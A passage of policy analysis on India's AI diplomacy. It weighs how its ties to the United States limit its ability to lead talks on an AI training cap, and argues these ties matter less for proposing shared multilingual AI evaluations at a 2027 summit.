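India has not fully sided with the United States, and three developments make it a little less dependent on Washington's goodwill. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control after the June order. India has also made an AI agreement with Germany, which Mahapatra expects to support joint projects and bring the two countries' rules closer together. Finally, Indian businesses can use Chinese models on Indian servers.

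India's ties to the United States therefore limit its diplomacy to different degrees, depending on what it asks for. They are a serious obstacle to leading talks on a training cap, because India would be asking Washington to restrain American companies while also asking for those companies' best models. They matter much less for shared tests of how AI performs in Hindi, Swahili or Bengali, because such tests would help American and Chinese developers sell their models abroad. India could bring a first set of these tests to the next AI summit, which Switzerland will chair in 2027.
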